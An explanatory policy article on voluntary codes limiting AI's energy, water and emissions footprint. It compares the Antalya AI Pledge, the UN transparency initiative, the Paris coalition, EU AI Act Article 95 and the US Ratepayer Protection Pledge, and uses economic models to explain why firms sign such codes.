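# Voluntary codes of conduct on the environmental impact of AI: when self-regulation works and what makes it credible

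## What is a voluntary environmental code for AI developers, and what would it cover?

A voluntary environmental code for AI developers is a written set of commitments on energy, water and emissions that companies accept without being legally required to. Developers are companies that train generative AI models or offer them for use. These models produce text, images, video or computer code on request. A company or government that formally accepts a code is a signatory. Signatories typically promise to measure and publish how much electricity and water their models use, and to reduce those amounts over time. Article 95 of the European Union's AI Act allows for such codes. In November 2026, Turkey and a UN agency launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge at the UN climate talks, as Borenstein and McDermott reported in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026).

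Voluntary environmental commitments are much older than AI. Chemical manufacturers, heavy industry and electronics firms have made commitments on pollution or energy that the law did not require, sometimes in partnership with a government. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades over whether such promises change what companies do, and the same doubt now applies to those made by AI developers.

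### Codes and their neighbours

Several other instruments are easy to confuse with a code. A company's own target, such as Google's goal of running on carbon-free energy at every hour of the day, is a promise that the company can rewrite by itself. Under a code, many companies accept the same text, so outsiders can compare them and no signatory can quietly change the wording. A negotiated agreement is made between an industry and a government, and the industry usually gets something in return. Under Britain's Climate Change Agreements, for example, companies that meet energy-efficiency targets pay less energy tax. In a public voluntary programme, the government designs the scheme and companies may join, as manufacturers do with Energy Star, the efficiency label that the US Environmental Protection Agency started in 1992.

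A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something. ISO 50001, for instance, sets out how an organisation should manage its energy use but doesn't limit how much it may consume. A company can follow the standard without promising anything to anyone, and the drafters of a code can use the standard's definitions instead of writing their own.

These categories overlap in practice. Since 2008 the European Commission has run what it calls a code of conduct for data centres, but by these definitions it is a public voluntary programme, because officials designed it. The Antalya pledge is a code because companies accept it by choice, but a government and a UN agency launched it, so it is not self-regulation in the strict sense of rules that an industry writes and applies to itself. These differences affect credibility because whoever writes the text decides how demanding it is, and a government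 that grants a tax discount can also withdraw it.

### Where the footprint arises, and who controls it

The environmental footprint of an AI model has five main sources: chip manufacturing, training, inference (running the trained model to answer requests), cooling, and electricity supply. Few companies are involved in all five. Usually one company, the developer, makes the model and another, the operator, runs the data centre. For example, OpenAI designed GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and trained it in Microsoft's data centres. Google does both, and also designs some of its own chips.

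Pew Research Center distinguishes three broad types of data centre. Hyperscale centres are warehouse-sized and typically hold at least 5,000 servers. Enterprise centres belong to businesses that use them for their own data. Colocation centres rent space to other businesses. Control can be split further in these centres, because the tenant may own the servers while the landlord owns the cooling plant.

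For the emissions from running a model, the arithmetic shows who can change what. Most estimation tools multiply the electricity that an AI system uses by the carbon released per unit of electricity, according to *Will businesses or laws and regulations ever prioritise environmental sustainability*, an essay by Duke University students for the OECD's AI policy site. Adding the building gives three factors:

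emissions = energy used by the computing equipment × PUE × carbon per unit of electricity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The lowest possible value is 1.0. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the equipment's energy use.

The developer has most influence over the first factor. Le Goff (2024), in *Recommandations pour une action publique en faveur d'une IA générative*, gives two examples. One is to use the smallest model that does the job, since simple tasks do not need tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other is early stopping, in which the software calculates a confidence score for the answer at each layer of the model and stops computing once the score is high enough. The choice of chip also affects the first factor, but here the developer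 depends on what chip designers sell and what the operator has installed.

The operator controls the second factor, since a developer that rents computing cannot replace the cooling system. But the operator cannot shrink a tenant's model. More parties influence the third factor. An operator decides where to build and which electricity contracts to sign, a tenant can often choose among regions, and utilities and governments decide which power stations get built.

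The formula does not include chip manufacture. Mining companies, refiners and chip factories cause that part of the environmental damage, much of it before a server is switched on. Developers and operators can influence it only as customers, through what hardware they order and how long they keep it.

Water follows a similar pattern. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a data centre uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. In Microsoft's figures from about 2023, some of them projections, WUE ranged from 0.03 in Ireland to 2.24 in Arizona. Those figures cover only water used on site, not water used by power stations. Le Goff reproduces a 2023 estimate by Li and colleagues that training GPT-3 in an average Microsoft data centre in the United States would have taken about 0.7 million litres on site and 4.7 million at the power stations. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the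 estimate illustrates how much water WUE can leave out. Eliminating on-site use would have cut the total by only about an eighth.

A company can count the carbon emissions from its electricity use in two ways. Location-based emissions depend on the mix of power stations on the local grid. A site that uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, has location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. Market-based emissions depend instead on the clean-energy contracts that the company has bought. If those contracts cover all of the site's electricity, the company can report market-based emissions of zero, even though the site's location-based emissions are still 40,000 tonnes.

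A code can therefore achieve only so much if one group signs without the other, because operators make the promises about buildings and developers make those about the size of models and how freely people use them. A developer that rents can still make promises about its leases, such as renting only where the landlord provides meter readings.

### How large the footprint is

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. A United Nations University report estimates 448 TWh for 2025, and about 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Associated Press' *Energy, water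 use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026). *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) gives the report's projection for 2030 as 935 TWh. The IEA's newest projection, from November 2026, is roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure is for the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of governments' existing policies.

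These projections have changed less than one might expect given the boom. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) already had a base case of 945 TWh. Estimates of current use go out of date faster. In October 2026, the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* still gave the world total as 415 TWh a year, about 70 TWh below the IEA's estimate for 2025.

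These totals cover email, video streaming and company records as well as AI. AI's share is growing fastest. The IEA found that electricity use in AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, and expects use in AI-focused centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. The energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years. The IEA calculates that if every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh of electricity a year. But people are also turning to video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents that carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A developer could therefore keep a promise about energy per simple query while its total consumption rose steeply.

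The emissions remain modest globally. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the present level and about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. People can cite these figures to argue that binding law is premature, because the share is small, or that it should come soon, because of the projected doubling.

### The Harvard study of 403 American data centres

A code's promises have to hold at individual data centres, and world totals reveal little about any one of them. In November 2026, a Harvard group published the first facility-level study of the largest American centres. The group's senior author, the biostatistician Francesca Dominici, recalls in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026) that the first obstacle was finding the buildings, because no authoritative public list of hyperscale centres exists. The researchers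 compiled their own inventory of 403 and checked each one against satellite images. They deliberately did not rely on companies' sustainability reports.

They then estimated each centre's electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025, modelling a range of operating scenarios because they could not observe how hard the machines were running. Finally, they used Environmental Protection Agency data to make a location-based estimate of each centre's carbon dioxide emissions, which reflects the mix of power plants on its regional grid.

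The central estimate of the data centres' electricity use was 82 TWh, about 1.8% of the US total, with scenarios ranging from 68 to 99 TWh. Their emissions were about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 21 to 31 million, roughly what Denmark emits. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of their power. Virginia had 142 of the centres and accounted for a quarter of the electricity use.

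A kilowatt-hour used in Wyoming caused over double the emissions of one used in Oregon, Dominici reports. Improving a building's PUE from 1.3 to 1.1, a big step, would save about 15% of the energy for the same computing. By the study's method, a commitment about where to build could therefore reduce emissions more than a commitment about cooling. However, the researchers divided each grid's existing emissions among its users and did not estimate which power station burns more fuel when a new data centre opens.

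Dominici puts the last peer-reviewed estimate at 10.5 million tonnes, from 2018 data, and told Borenstein and McDermott that the new figure is two to three times what previous studies had shown. Some of that increase must be real growth, since the data are six years apart, but some probably comes from differences in method.

*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gives a much higher estimate of more than 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases. It covers 2,132 American data centres of all kinds, and this wider sample explains much of the gap, though apparently not all of it. The 2024 paper estimates that data centres use more than 4% of US electricity, which works out at between 21 and 26 million tonnes for each percentage point, compared with about 14 million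 in the newer study. The share of electricity from fossil fuels is nearly the same in both, so the two analyses must have used quite different figures for the carbon emitted per unit of electricity.

Several outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott that the new study's conclusions were realistic and that modelling was reasonable when companies are not open about their power use. If operators published meter readings for each site, researchers would not need scenarios to estimate consumption. These readings are the most basic disclosure a code could secure, and operators would lose little except secrecy by publishing them.

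### Le Goff's proposal for a code

Thomas Le Goff raised the idea of a code in early 2024, well before the climate talks at Antalya, in a contribution posted for the work of France's interministerial committee on generative AI, which the government had set up to advise it. Le Goff, who holds a doctorate in law, worked in the legal department of the electricity company EDF but wrote in a personal capacity. The contribution recommended, among other things, that the state study whether it would be desirable and feasible to offer generative AI developers incentives to regulate their own environmental impact through a code of conduct. This was a cautious request, and Le Goff did not draft a code or say what the incentives should be.

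International bodies had already endorsed the principle that AI's environmental impact should be reduced. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, for instance, says that everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle should help do this. Yet no binding rule had followed, and Le Goff offers three explanations. Precise data on the footprint had long been missing, so neither the public nor the authorities grasped the problem. Politicians and companies are slow to act on a risk that is neither immediate nor firmly established. And generative AI was changing so fast and unpredictably that any attempt to fix a regulatory framework would be futile. Le Goff accepts this last point but denies that it excuses inaction, since voluntary measures let the state encourage better practice before it knows enough to legislate.

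The proposal allowed for law as well as codes, since the same list includes a study of how to build proportionate binding regulation "sans brider l'innovation" (without reining in innovation). Le Goff also wanted public reference data on AI's footprint, and a voluntary scheme in which officials would help individual projects measure and reduce their impact and learn from them what good practice looks like. Another item is incentives for developers to buy low-carbon electricity. These would suit a large nuclear generator such as EDF, though many people with no stake recommend them too.

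The paper's footprint figures are out of date, since they concern models such as GPT-3, whose initial training took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours. Some of the paper's reasons have held up better than others.

The lack of data on AI's environmental impact is an awkward reason to prefer a voluntary code to legislation. The drafters of a code need baseline figures as much as legislators do, and the companies that hold those figures can keep them private by declining to sign. A law that required only disclosure would address the lack of data more directly.

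The argument that AI changes too fast for legislation has held up better, at least for models. If, in early 2024, a legislature had capped the energy a developer could use per request, a cap that was tight for text queries then would be about a hundred times too loose by 2026, at the rate of improvement the IEA reports. It might also have outlawed the reasoning and agentic uses that appeared in the meantime. Signatories can revise a voluntary code in months, if they want to.

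Buildings change more slowly, and European regulators are already moving to regulate them. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a common rating scheme for data centres' energy and water use, and it plans to propose legislation on minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027. Both measures concern data centres, so developers would still decide how large a model to train and how much computing to use for each answer.

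## Which voluntary commitments exist now, and who has signed them?

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of 36 government frameworks on AI's environmental impact have legal force. The index covers national policy in 135 countries up to September 2025 and does not assess companies. Across all the subjects it examines, it found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active.

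Five voluntary instruments matter most for companies at the end of 2026. Two come from the UN system, one from a summit in Paris, one from EU law and one from the White House. The EU has also drafted a voluntary agreement on data centres. Seven large American technology companies have signed the White House pledge, which covers electricity bills, not emissions.

### The Antalya AI Pledge

Turkey, which hosted the COP31 climate talks, released the text in October 2026. It launched the pledge on 16 November with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments, companies, investors, universities, cities and campaign groups can all sign. Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* commit to four actions:

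1. Power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, for example by raising the share of data centres that run on zero- and low-emission energy, cooling them efficiently, and "appropriately allocating" the cost of new infrastructure such as transmission lines.
2. Design, manage or buy AI responsibly throughout its life, for example by applying international standards and by reusing and recycling hardware.
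3. Support the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts, for example through international cooperation on measurement and the sharing of results.
4. Strengthen finance and technical infrastructure for AI that helps with climate change, particularly in developing countries.

The specific measures are only examples, so a signatory can pursue each aim by other means. None of the four actions includes a percentage, a baseline year or a deadline. Suppose an operator uses 100 units of electricity, half of it from low-emission sources, and a few years later uses 200 units, 60% of it from low-emission sources. Its low-emission share has risen, in line with the first action, but its use of high-emission electricity has grown from 50 units to 80.

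Under the third action, signatories promise only to *support* assessment and reporting, so a developer could sign and still keep secret how much electricity its models use. The fourth action would fund uses of AI such as early warning of disasters and monitoring of emissions, rather than address AI's own footprint. These uses could do a great deal of good in poorer countries but would add to the computing that the other actions address.

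Under an earlier clause, the pledge's objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". Signatories carry them out in line with national circumstances and law, including the law on data sharing and disclosure, which a company that prefers secrecy could cite. Still, there is a case for such wording, because a text open to every government and company has to fit very different legal systems, and a stricter one would probably have attracted even fewer signatures.

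Signatories can add more specific commitments by ticking boxes in an annex. Annex A, for governments, includes boxes for asking AI providers to disclose energy and environmental data under international standards, compiling a national inventory of digital technology's energy use and greenhouse gases, and requiring AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy. Governments that tick a box only "indicate our interest and priorities", and the items on disclosure and clean power are to be carried out "progressively", with no completion date.

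Even so, the clean-power box could matter more to companies than anything in the main text. A government that ticks it says it intends to impose a requirement, and the annex lists national laws and public procurement as ways to do that. If South Korea, for instance, followed through, data centres there could face a binding rule even if their owners had never signed anything. Companies and other organisations have their own annex. Signatories can add commitments on subjects such as green data-centre requirements, AI skills and computing capacity (ITU, 2026).

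ITU recommends measuring impact with international standards, including its own new guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. The pledge's only check is a yearly stocktake at the UN climate talks, to be held four times, from COP32 in late 2027 through 2030. ITU says this will ensure accountability, but the pledge invites signatories to review their *collective* progress, so each company can blame the others if their combined emissions rise. Nobody is responsible for comparing the boxes a company ticked with its conduct, and the main text contains no penalty for a breach, not even removal from the list.

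Three weeks before the launch, Evan Tachovsky, chief data and AI officer of the World Resources Institute, an American environmental research organisation, raised the same problem in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). Tachovsky welcomed the pledge's direction but found that it lacked accountability mechanisms, a commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres, and safeguards for water and air quality. The pledge mentions water efficiency as a feature of good design, but an efficient data centre can still take too much water from a dry town.

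On the morning of the launch, Turkey's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, announced 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Agency's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). That is a little over three commitments per endorser. If endorsers made these commitments by ticking boxes, as seems likely, the total is a poor measure of how much anyone will do.

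The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements by the end of its launch, nine of them from countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only significant user of AI among the nine, and the others were small countries. Alibaba, which trains AI models and runs data centres, was the only large technology company to endorse the pledge. Most of the other endorsements came from smaller companies, think tanks and campaign groups.

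Ninety signatories is a low number for a text of this kind. Two years earlier, a declaration on green digital action at COP29 in Baku drew more than 1,000 endorsements by ITU's count. But who signs matters more than how many sign, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon together would bring far more electricity use under the pledge than a thousand think tanks.

The list may grow, because ITU is keeping the pledge open until COP32 and is in contact with major technology companies. After the summit, ITU's *Green Digital Action* page still invited endorsements but gave no new total.

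### The UN transparency initiative

In a speech in London on 23 June 2026, five months before Antalya, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked companies for considerably more. He proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which AI companies would measure and disclose their carbon pollution, water use and land use. He also called on them to commit to powering their facilities with renewable electricity by 2030 (St. John, *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*, 2026).

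Here each company would publish its own figures, and the energy goal has a date. The goal is also ambitious. According to the IEA figures that St. John gives, renewables supply about 27% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide, coal about 30%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%. Nuclear power isn't renewable, so a data centre that ran entirely on it would satisfy the Antalya pledge's wording on low-emission energy but not Guterres's goal. Amazon and Google both plan to use nuclear power. The difficulty of meeting the goal would also depend on whether companies could count clean-energy contracts, as they do for market-based emissions.

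*UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (Schonhardt, 2026) cites a UN official who said that UN officials had not consulted the industry before the announcement. St. John's account of the speech mentions no signatories, auditor or penalty. The initiative is therefore a public demand and not yet a code. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so others will have to recruit the companies.

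### The Paris coalition

The Coalition for Sustainable AI began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and mostly gathers other people's work. Its stated aim is to keep AI within "planetary boundaries", the limits on how much damage the Earth's natural systems can absorb. It publishes an inventory of about 30 projects, chosen after consulting its members. The largest group is tools for measuring and reporting, such as CodeCarbon, a free program that estimates the carbon dioxide emissions from a computing task.

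A few entries in the inventory are themselves voluntary commitments. In the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, for instance, more than 100 operators and trade associations have agreed to make data centres climate neutral by 2030. The inventory also includes ten guiding principles from India's 2026 AI summit for building AI that uses fewer resources. Twenty-two nations back those principles, more than twice as many as endorsed the Antalya pledge at its launch. Promises and checks differ from project to project, so an outsider can learn little about a company's emissions from its membership in the coalition.

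The coalition may be most useful on standards. France, ITU and two international standards bodies, ISO and IEEE, lead an effort to prevent the spread of incompatible methods for measuring AI's environmental impact. The Antalya pledge depends on this work because it relies on internationally recognised standards without specifying which one companies must use. If one method includes chip manufacturing and another leaves it out, two companies could both report honestly and still produce figures that can't be compared.

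### Article 95 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but Article 95 requires officials at the European Commission and in the member states to help draw up voluntary codes of conduct on several subjects. Under paragraph 2(b), a code can cover assessing and reducing AI's environmental impact, including through energy-efficient programming and efficient ways to design, train and use AI.

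Those examples all concern the energy used by computing equipment, the part of the footprint that developers influence most. A code that followed them closely would leave cooling and electricity supply to other rules, although the article does not exclude either.

The article is stricter than the Antalya pledge about how drafters frame a promise. A code needs clear objectives and key performance indicators, which are numbers that show whether companies have met the objectives. "Halve the electricity used per thousand image requests by 2028" would meet this requirement, but "use less energy" would not. The drafters can be a single company, a group of companies or a trade association, with or without the involvement of academics and campaigners. They decide how ambitious the objectives are, so they could choose a target that is measurable but easy to meet.

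Article 95 also sets no deadline for producing a code, and it provides no auditor or penalty for codes on the environment. Its only duty falls on officials, who can do little to help if no company volunteers.

No environmental code under Article 95 of the EU AI Act seems to exist yet. The Paris coalition's inventory includes European work on standards and a French guide to "frugal" AI, but no such code. The inventory may be incomplete, though a code of that kind would be an obvious thing to include. Companies have signed a different EU text, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they meet duties already in the Act.

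Later amendments have not changed the environmental clause in Article 95. The only visible change to the article is in paragraph 4, where a newer wording adds small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger than small businesses, to the firms whose needs officials must consider.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, another large American developer, did not sign. The pledge concerns the bills of utility customers, who are known as ratepayers.

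The White House's *RATEPAYER PROTECTION PLEDGE PROCLAMATION* (2026) summarises the terms. The companies guarantee that their data centres' energy needs will not raise American households' electricity bills. They will "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need, and pay for all new power lines and other delivery equipment that serve their data centres. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. They also promise to invest in local communities and to work with grid operators on reliability.

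A utility may build a power station for a data centre that later closes or needs less electricity than its owner forecast. The promise to pay for unused electricity is meant to keep the utility's other customers from having to pay for the plant.

The proclamation does not address carbon emissions, water or the choice of fuel. E&E News' *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* describes developers as committing to pay their fair share of water use as well as energy, but the March text does not mention water. A company could fully meet the pledge by building either a gas-fired power station or a solar farm beside its data centre.

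The government has since made that first option easier. In July the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that the Acid Rain Program, a federal scheme to limit pollution from power stations, does not apply to plants that are not connected to the public grid. The agency said this would help get more such plants built for data centres and further the pledge's principles, according to tED Magazine's *Trump Administration Expands Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

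The pledge could still affect energy use indirectly, because companies that pay the full cost of their power have more reason not to waste it. But if they owe the same amount whether or not they use the electricity, switching off a machine saves them little.

The same July event added many signatories. The White House's figures are 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data-centre developers, according to Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. The new names include Duke Energy, NextEra Energy, Equinix and Digital Realty. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* counts 28 data-centre developers and also lists 106 energy cooperatives. All 23 governors are Republicans, and Democratic governors' offices said the White House had not approached them, according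 to Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*.

According to EPA (2026), the pledge will now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure is a share of the electricity supply and does not measure the share of data centres covered.

The proclamation includes no auditor, deadline or penalty. In Evergreen Action's *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026), the climate campaign group's director, Lena Moffitt, said the pledge has "no teeth and no consequences if they break it". That is true of the pledge itself, but if a company later agrees separate rates with a utility, the utility can enforce that contract like any other. State regulators, who generally approve electricity rates, can also reject terms that would shift costs to households. However, nothing in the pledge can force a company to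 negotiate or to accept a particular price.

The guarantee about household costs is harder to check than the promises about payment. Bills also change with fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old equipment, so anyone checking the guarantee would have to estimate what households would have paid if nobody had built the data centres. Forecasts already differ. President Trump promised in July that bills would come down, while the consulting firm ICF projects that rising electricity demand could increase monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, Boak and Daly report.

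Some signatories may also be opposing laws that would enforce the pledge. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, told Boak and Daly that the technology companies signing the pledge were also fighting state-level efforts to force them to keep it. He was speaking of California, where the industry opposes a bill to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but if it already intends to pay these costs, a law requiring payment should cost it little unless the law is badly drafted or goes further than the pledge.

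### The five instruments compared

| Instrument | Main promise | Deadline | Who has accepted it | How companies measure progress | Who checks, and what follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antalya AI Pledge (November 2026) | Cleaner power, responsible design, support for reporting, finance for climate uses of AI | None for the actions; yearly stocktakes through 2030 | 90 endorsers at launch, including nine countries and Alibaba | International standards, including ITU's | Signatories review collective progress; no penalty |
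| UN AI Environmental Transparency Initiative (June 2026) | Disclose carbon, water and land use; run on renewable electricity | 2030 for renewable electricity | No reported signatories | Companies' own disclosures | No reported checker or penalty |
| Paris coalition (February 2025) | Shared work on measuring and reducing AI's impact | Varies by project | Coalition members; each project has its own participants | Varies by project | Varies by project |
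| Article 95 of the EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce environmental impact, if companies write a code | None | No known environmental code | Indicators that each code must contain | Left to each code |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge (March 2026) | Pay for new generation and grid upgrades so that household bills do not rise | None | Seven technology companies in March; 23 governors and at least 187 companies by July | No common measure | No checker or penalty; utilities can enforce any contracts that follow |

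### Why American companies signed one pledge and not the other

The companies have explained very little, so their reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment on the Antalya pledge. Amazon declined to discuss it and pointed to its own climate targets instead.

Cost explains little about which commitments companies sign. The Antalya text would have obliged Google or Microsoft to do almost nothing, while the Ratepayer pledge, taken literally, commits them to paying for power they may never use. If companies simply avoided expensive promises, they would have signed the first and refused the second. But the Ratepayer pledge may cost less than it appears to. Dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions have moved to make data centres pay for their electricity, so signatories would probably have had to do some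 of what they promised anyway.

A better explanation is that the Ratepayer pledge helps companies address public opposition that could stop them from building data centres. That opposition has spread among voters of both parties, partly because of electricity prices, and in July New York's governor ordered a one-year ban on building large data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national ban on new ones. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, called the pledge "a much better approach to affordability" than Sanders's ban. Companies could hope that signing would calm voters and weaken the case for a ban, while staying away from Antalya carried no comparable risk.

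Politics probably matters too. Trump has withdrawn the United States from the UN climate process and favours fossil fuels, and the federal government has been absent from the talks for two years running. American companies that want permits and goodwill from his administration have a reason to side with him, and might fear that signing a UN climate text would put these at risk. No public evidence shows that officials discouraged anyone from signing. Some shareholders are pressing companies in the opposite direction, because they worry about data centres' environmental impact and the opposition it provokes.

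Companies may also have been wary of disclosure. The proclamation includes no request for signatories to publish their electricity use. The Antalya pledge doesn't require this either, but it encourages common measurement methods and yearly reviews, and a company that expects those to become stricter might prefer not to sign. Any such concern evidently didn't stop Alibaba from signing.

American companies may also have had too little time to sign. The text came out only three weeks before the launch, which is a short time for a large company's lawyers to approve a public commitment. If that was the main obstacle, American signatures should appear well before the pledge closes at COP32.

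## Why would a company sign a code that costs it money?

Seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer pledge while dozens of states were already moving to make data centres pay for their power. Economists who study voluntary commitments would have expected that. Their main explanation is that a company spends money no law requires it to spend because it expects to spend more if it does nothing. They also point to reputation, and to promises that cost nothing because the company already planned to do the work.

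### Heading off a costlier law

Campaigning for a law is expensive because people have to organise, hire lawyers and persuade legislators, so they will only do it if the law would improve things enough. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that an industry can therefore prevent a law by voluntarily making some of the improvements it would require, enough that the rest are no longer worth a campaign, which economists call pre-emption.

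Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, put the idea in a simple form. Let M be the cut in pollution that the law would require, V the cut that the industry makes voluntarily, k the cost of a campaign, and ρ the chance that a campaign succeeds. Campaigners go ahead only if ρ × (M − V) is greater than k. The smallest voluntary cut that keeps them at home is therefore:

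V = M − k/ρ

Suppose the law would require a cut of 100 units, and campaigning for it costs campaigners as much as a cut of 10 units is worth to them. If the campaign has a 90% chance of success, the industry must cut 89 units to prevent the campaign. At a 50% chance it must cut 80 units, and at 15% only 33.

In the model, the industry pre-empts a law with voluntary cuts when this costs less than waiting does on average. Costs rise with the square of the cut, so making 80% of the cut the law would require costs 64% as much as making all of it. If the law has a 90% chance of passing, pre-emption costs 79% of the law's full cost and waiting costs 90% on average, so the industry acts. It also acts when the chance is 15%, because pre-emption then takes only 33% of the full cut and costs 11%, compared with 15% for waiting. At 50% it does nothing, because pre-emption would cost 64% and waiting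 costs 50%.

So companies can take less voluntary action when a law becomes more likely. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who expect voluntary approaches to work best under a strong threat of regulation. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, too, nobody acts without a threat, but they suggest that voluntary action on an issue might begin early, drop off, and then pick up again when a law is close.

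A government can also bargain with the industry directly. A company that faces a 60% chance of a law costing it 100 should accept any agreement that costs it less than 60. If the chance falls to 30%, it should accept only agreements that cost less than 30. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that agreements generally require more clean-up when a law is more likely. They also showed that when only one company is involved, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off, but free-riding can prevent one when there are several companies.

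### Ten companies and one tempting exit

Suppose ten equal companies face a possible law that would cost each of them 100 and has a 60% chance of passing if there is no code. Signing a code costs a company 40, but this counts towards the cost of the law, so a signatory pays only another 60 if the law passes. Each signature lowers the chance of the law passing by 5 percentage points.

If nobody signs, each company expects to pay 60. If all ten sign, the chance of a law falls to 10% and each expects to pay 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 46, so they are all better off with the code. But if nine sign and one stays out, the chance of a law is 15%. The company that stayed out has spent nothing, so it expects to pay 0.15 × 100 = 15, which is 31 less than if it had signed.

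| Companies that sign | Chance of a law | Expected cost to a signatory | Expected cost to a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 60 |
| 1 | 55% | 73 | 55 |
| 5 | 35% | 61 | 35 |
| 6 | 30% | 58 | 30 |
| 9 | 15% | 49 | 15 |
| 10 | 10% | 46 | – |

The first company to sign raises its own expected cost from 60 to 73, a loss of 13. The loss grows by 2 with each further signature, because each one makes the law less likely and so reduces the value of the head start that signing gives a company. Without an added incentive, none of the ten companies signs. To keep all ten in the code, a reward for signing or a penalty for staying out must be worth more than 31, almost a third of the law's cost. With a reward of 20, only four sign.

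Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached the more hopeful result that a code can meet its target even when half the industry contributes nothing. In their simplest case, two firms each emit 10 units of pollution. A regulator wants a total of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. If both firms cut to 8 units, each earns $96. Under the tax, each earns $64. If one firm does all the cutting, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. The firm that cuts would rather be the other one, but it won't quit, because quitting would bring the tax and leave it with $64.

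The agreement works because the threat is all or nothing, so a participant that leaves knows the tax will follow. Dawson and Segerson prove that with more firms, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. A larger group can lose a member and carry on, so one will leave.

By the same reasoning, part of the ten-company code can survive. Six signatories would expect to pay 58 each, slightly less than the 60 they would pay with no code, while five would expect to pay 61 each. Suppose everyone understands that the signatories will abandon the code, before spending anything, if fewer than six remain. Then none of the six gains by leaving, and the other four free-ride, paying 30 each. A stricter rule that all ten must sign would not be credible. If one company dropped out, the other nine would carry on, because they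 would expect to pay 49 each by doing so and 60 by giving up.

Now suppose that the chance of a law without a code is 30%, and that a full code would remove it altogether. Joint signing costs each company 40, while waiting costs 30. The ten would refuse to sign even if they could bind one another perfectly, so they would have no reason to design a penalty for defectors. With these costs, joint signing pays only if the chance of a law is above 40%. Below that, somebody outside the industry has to make up the difference. Keeping the last company in also takes a larger reward than before. A lone defector would now expect to pay 3, so the reward would have to be worth more than 37.

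### A good name that outsiders cannot use

A lower chance of a law benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to bring it about, so only a reward limited to signatories could close the gap of 31.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, think a programme's reputation can reward companies for joining. They draw on the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs, which deals with benefits that members can share without using them up and that non-members cannot have. If a company cut its pollution alone, most outsiders would never know. If it joins a respected programme, its customers, neighbours and regulators can easily tell it apart from companies that did not join.

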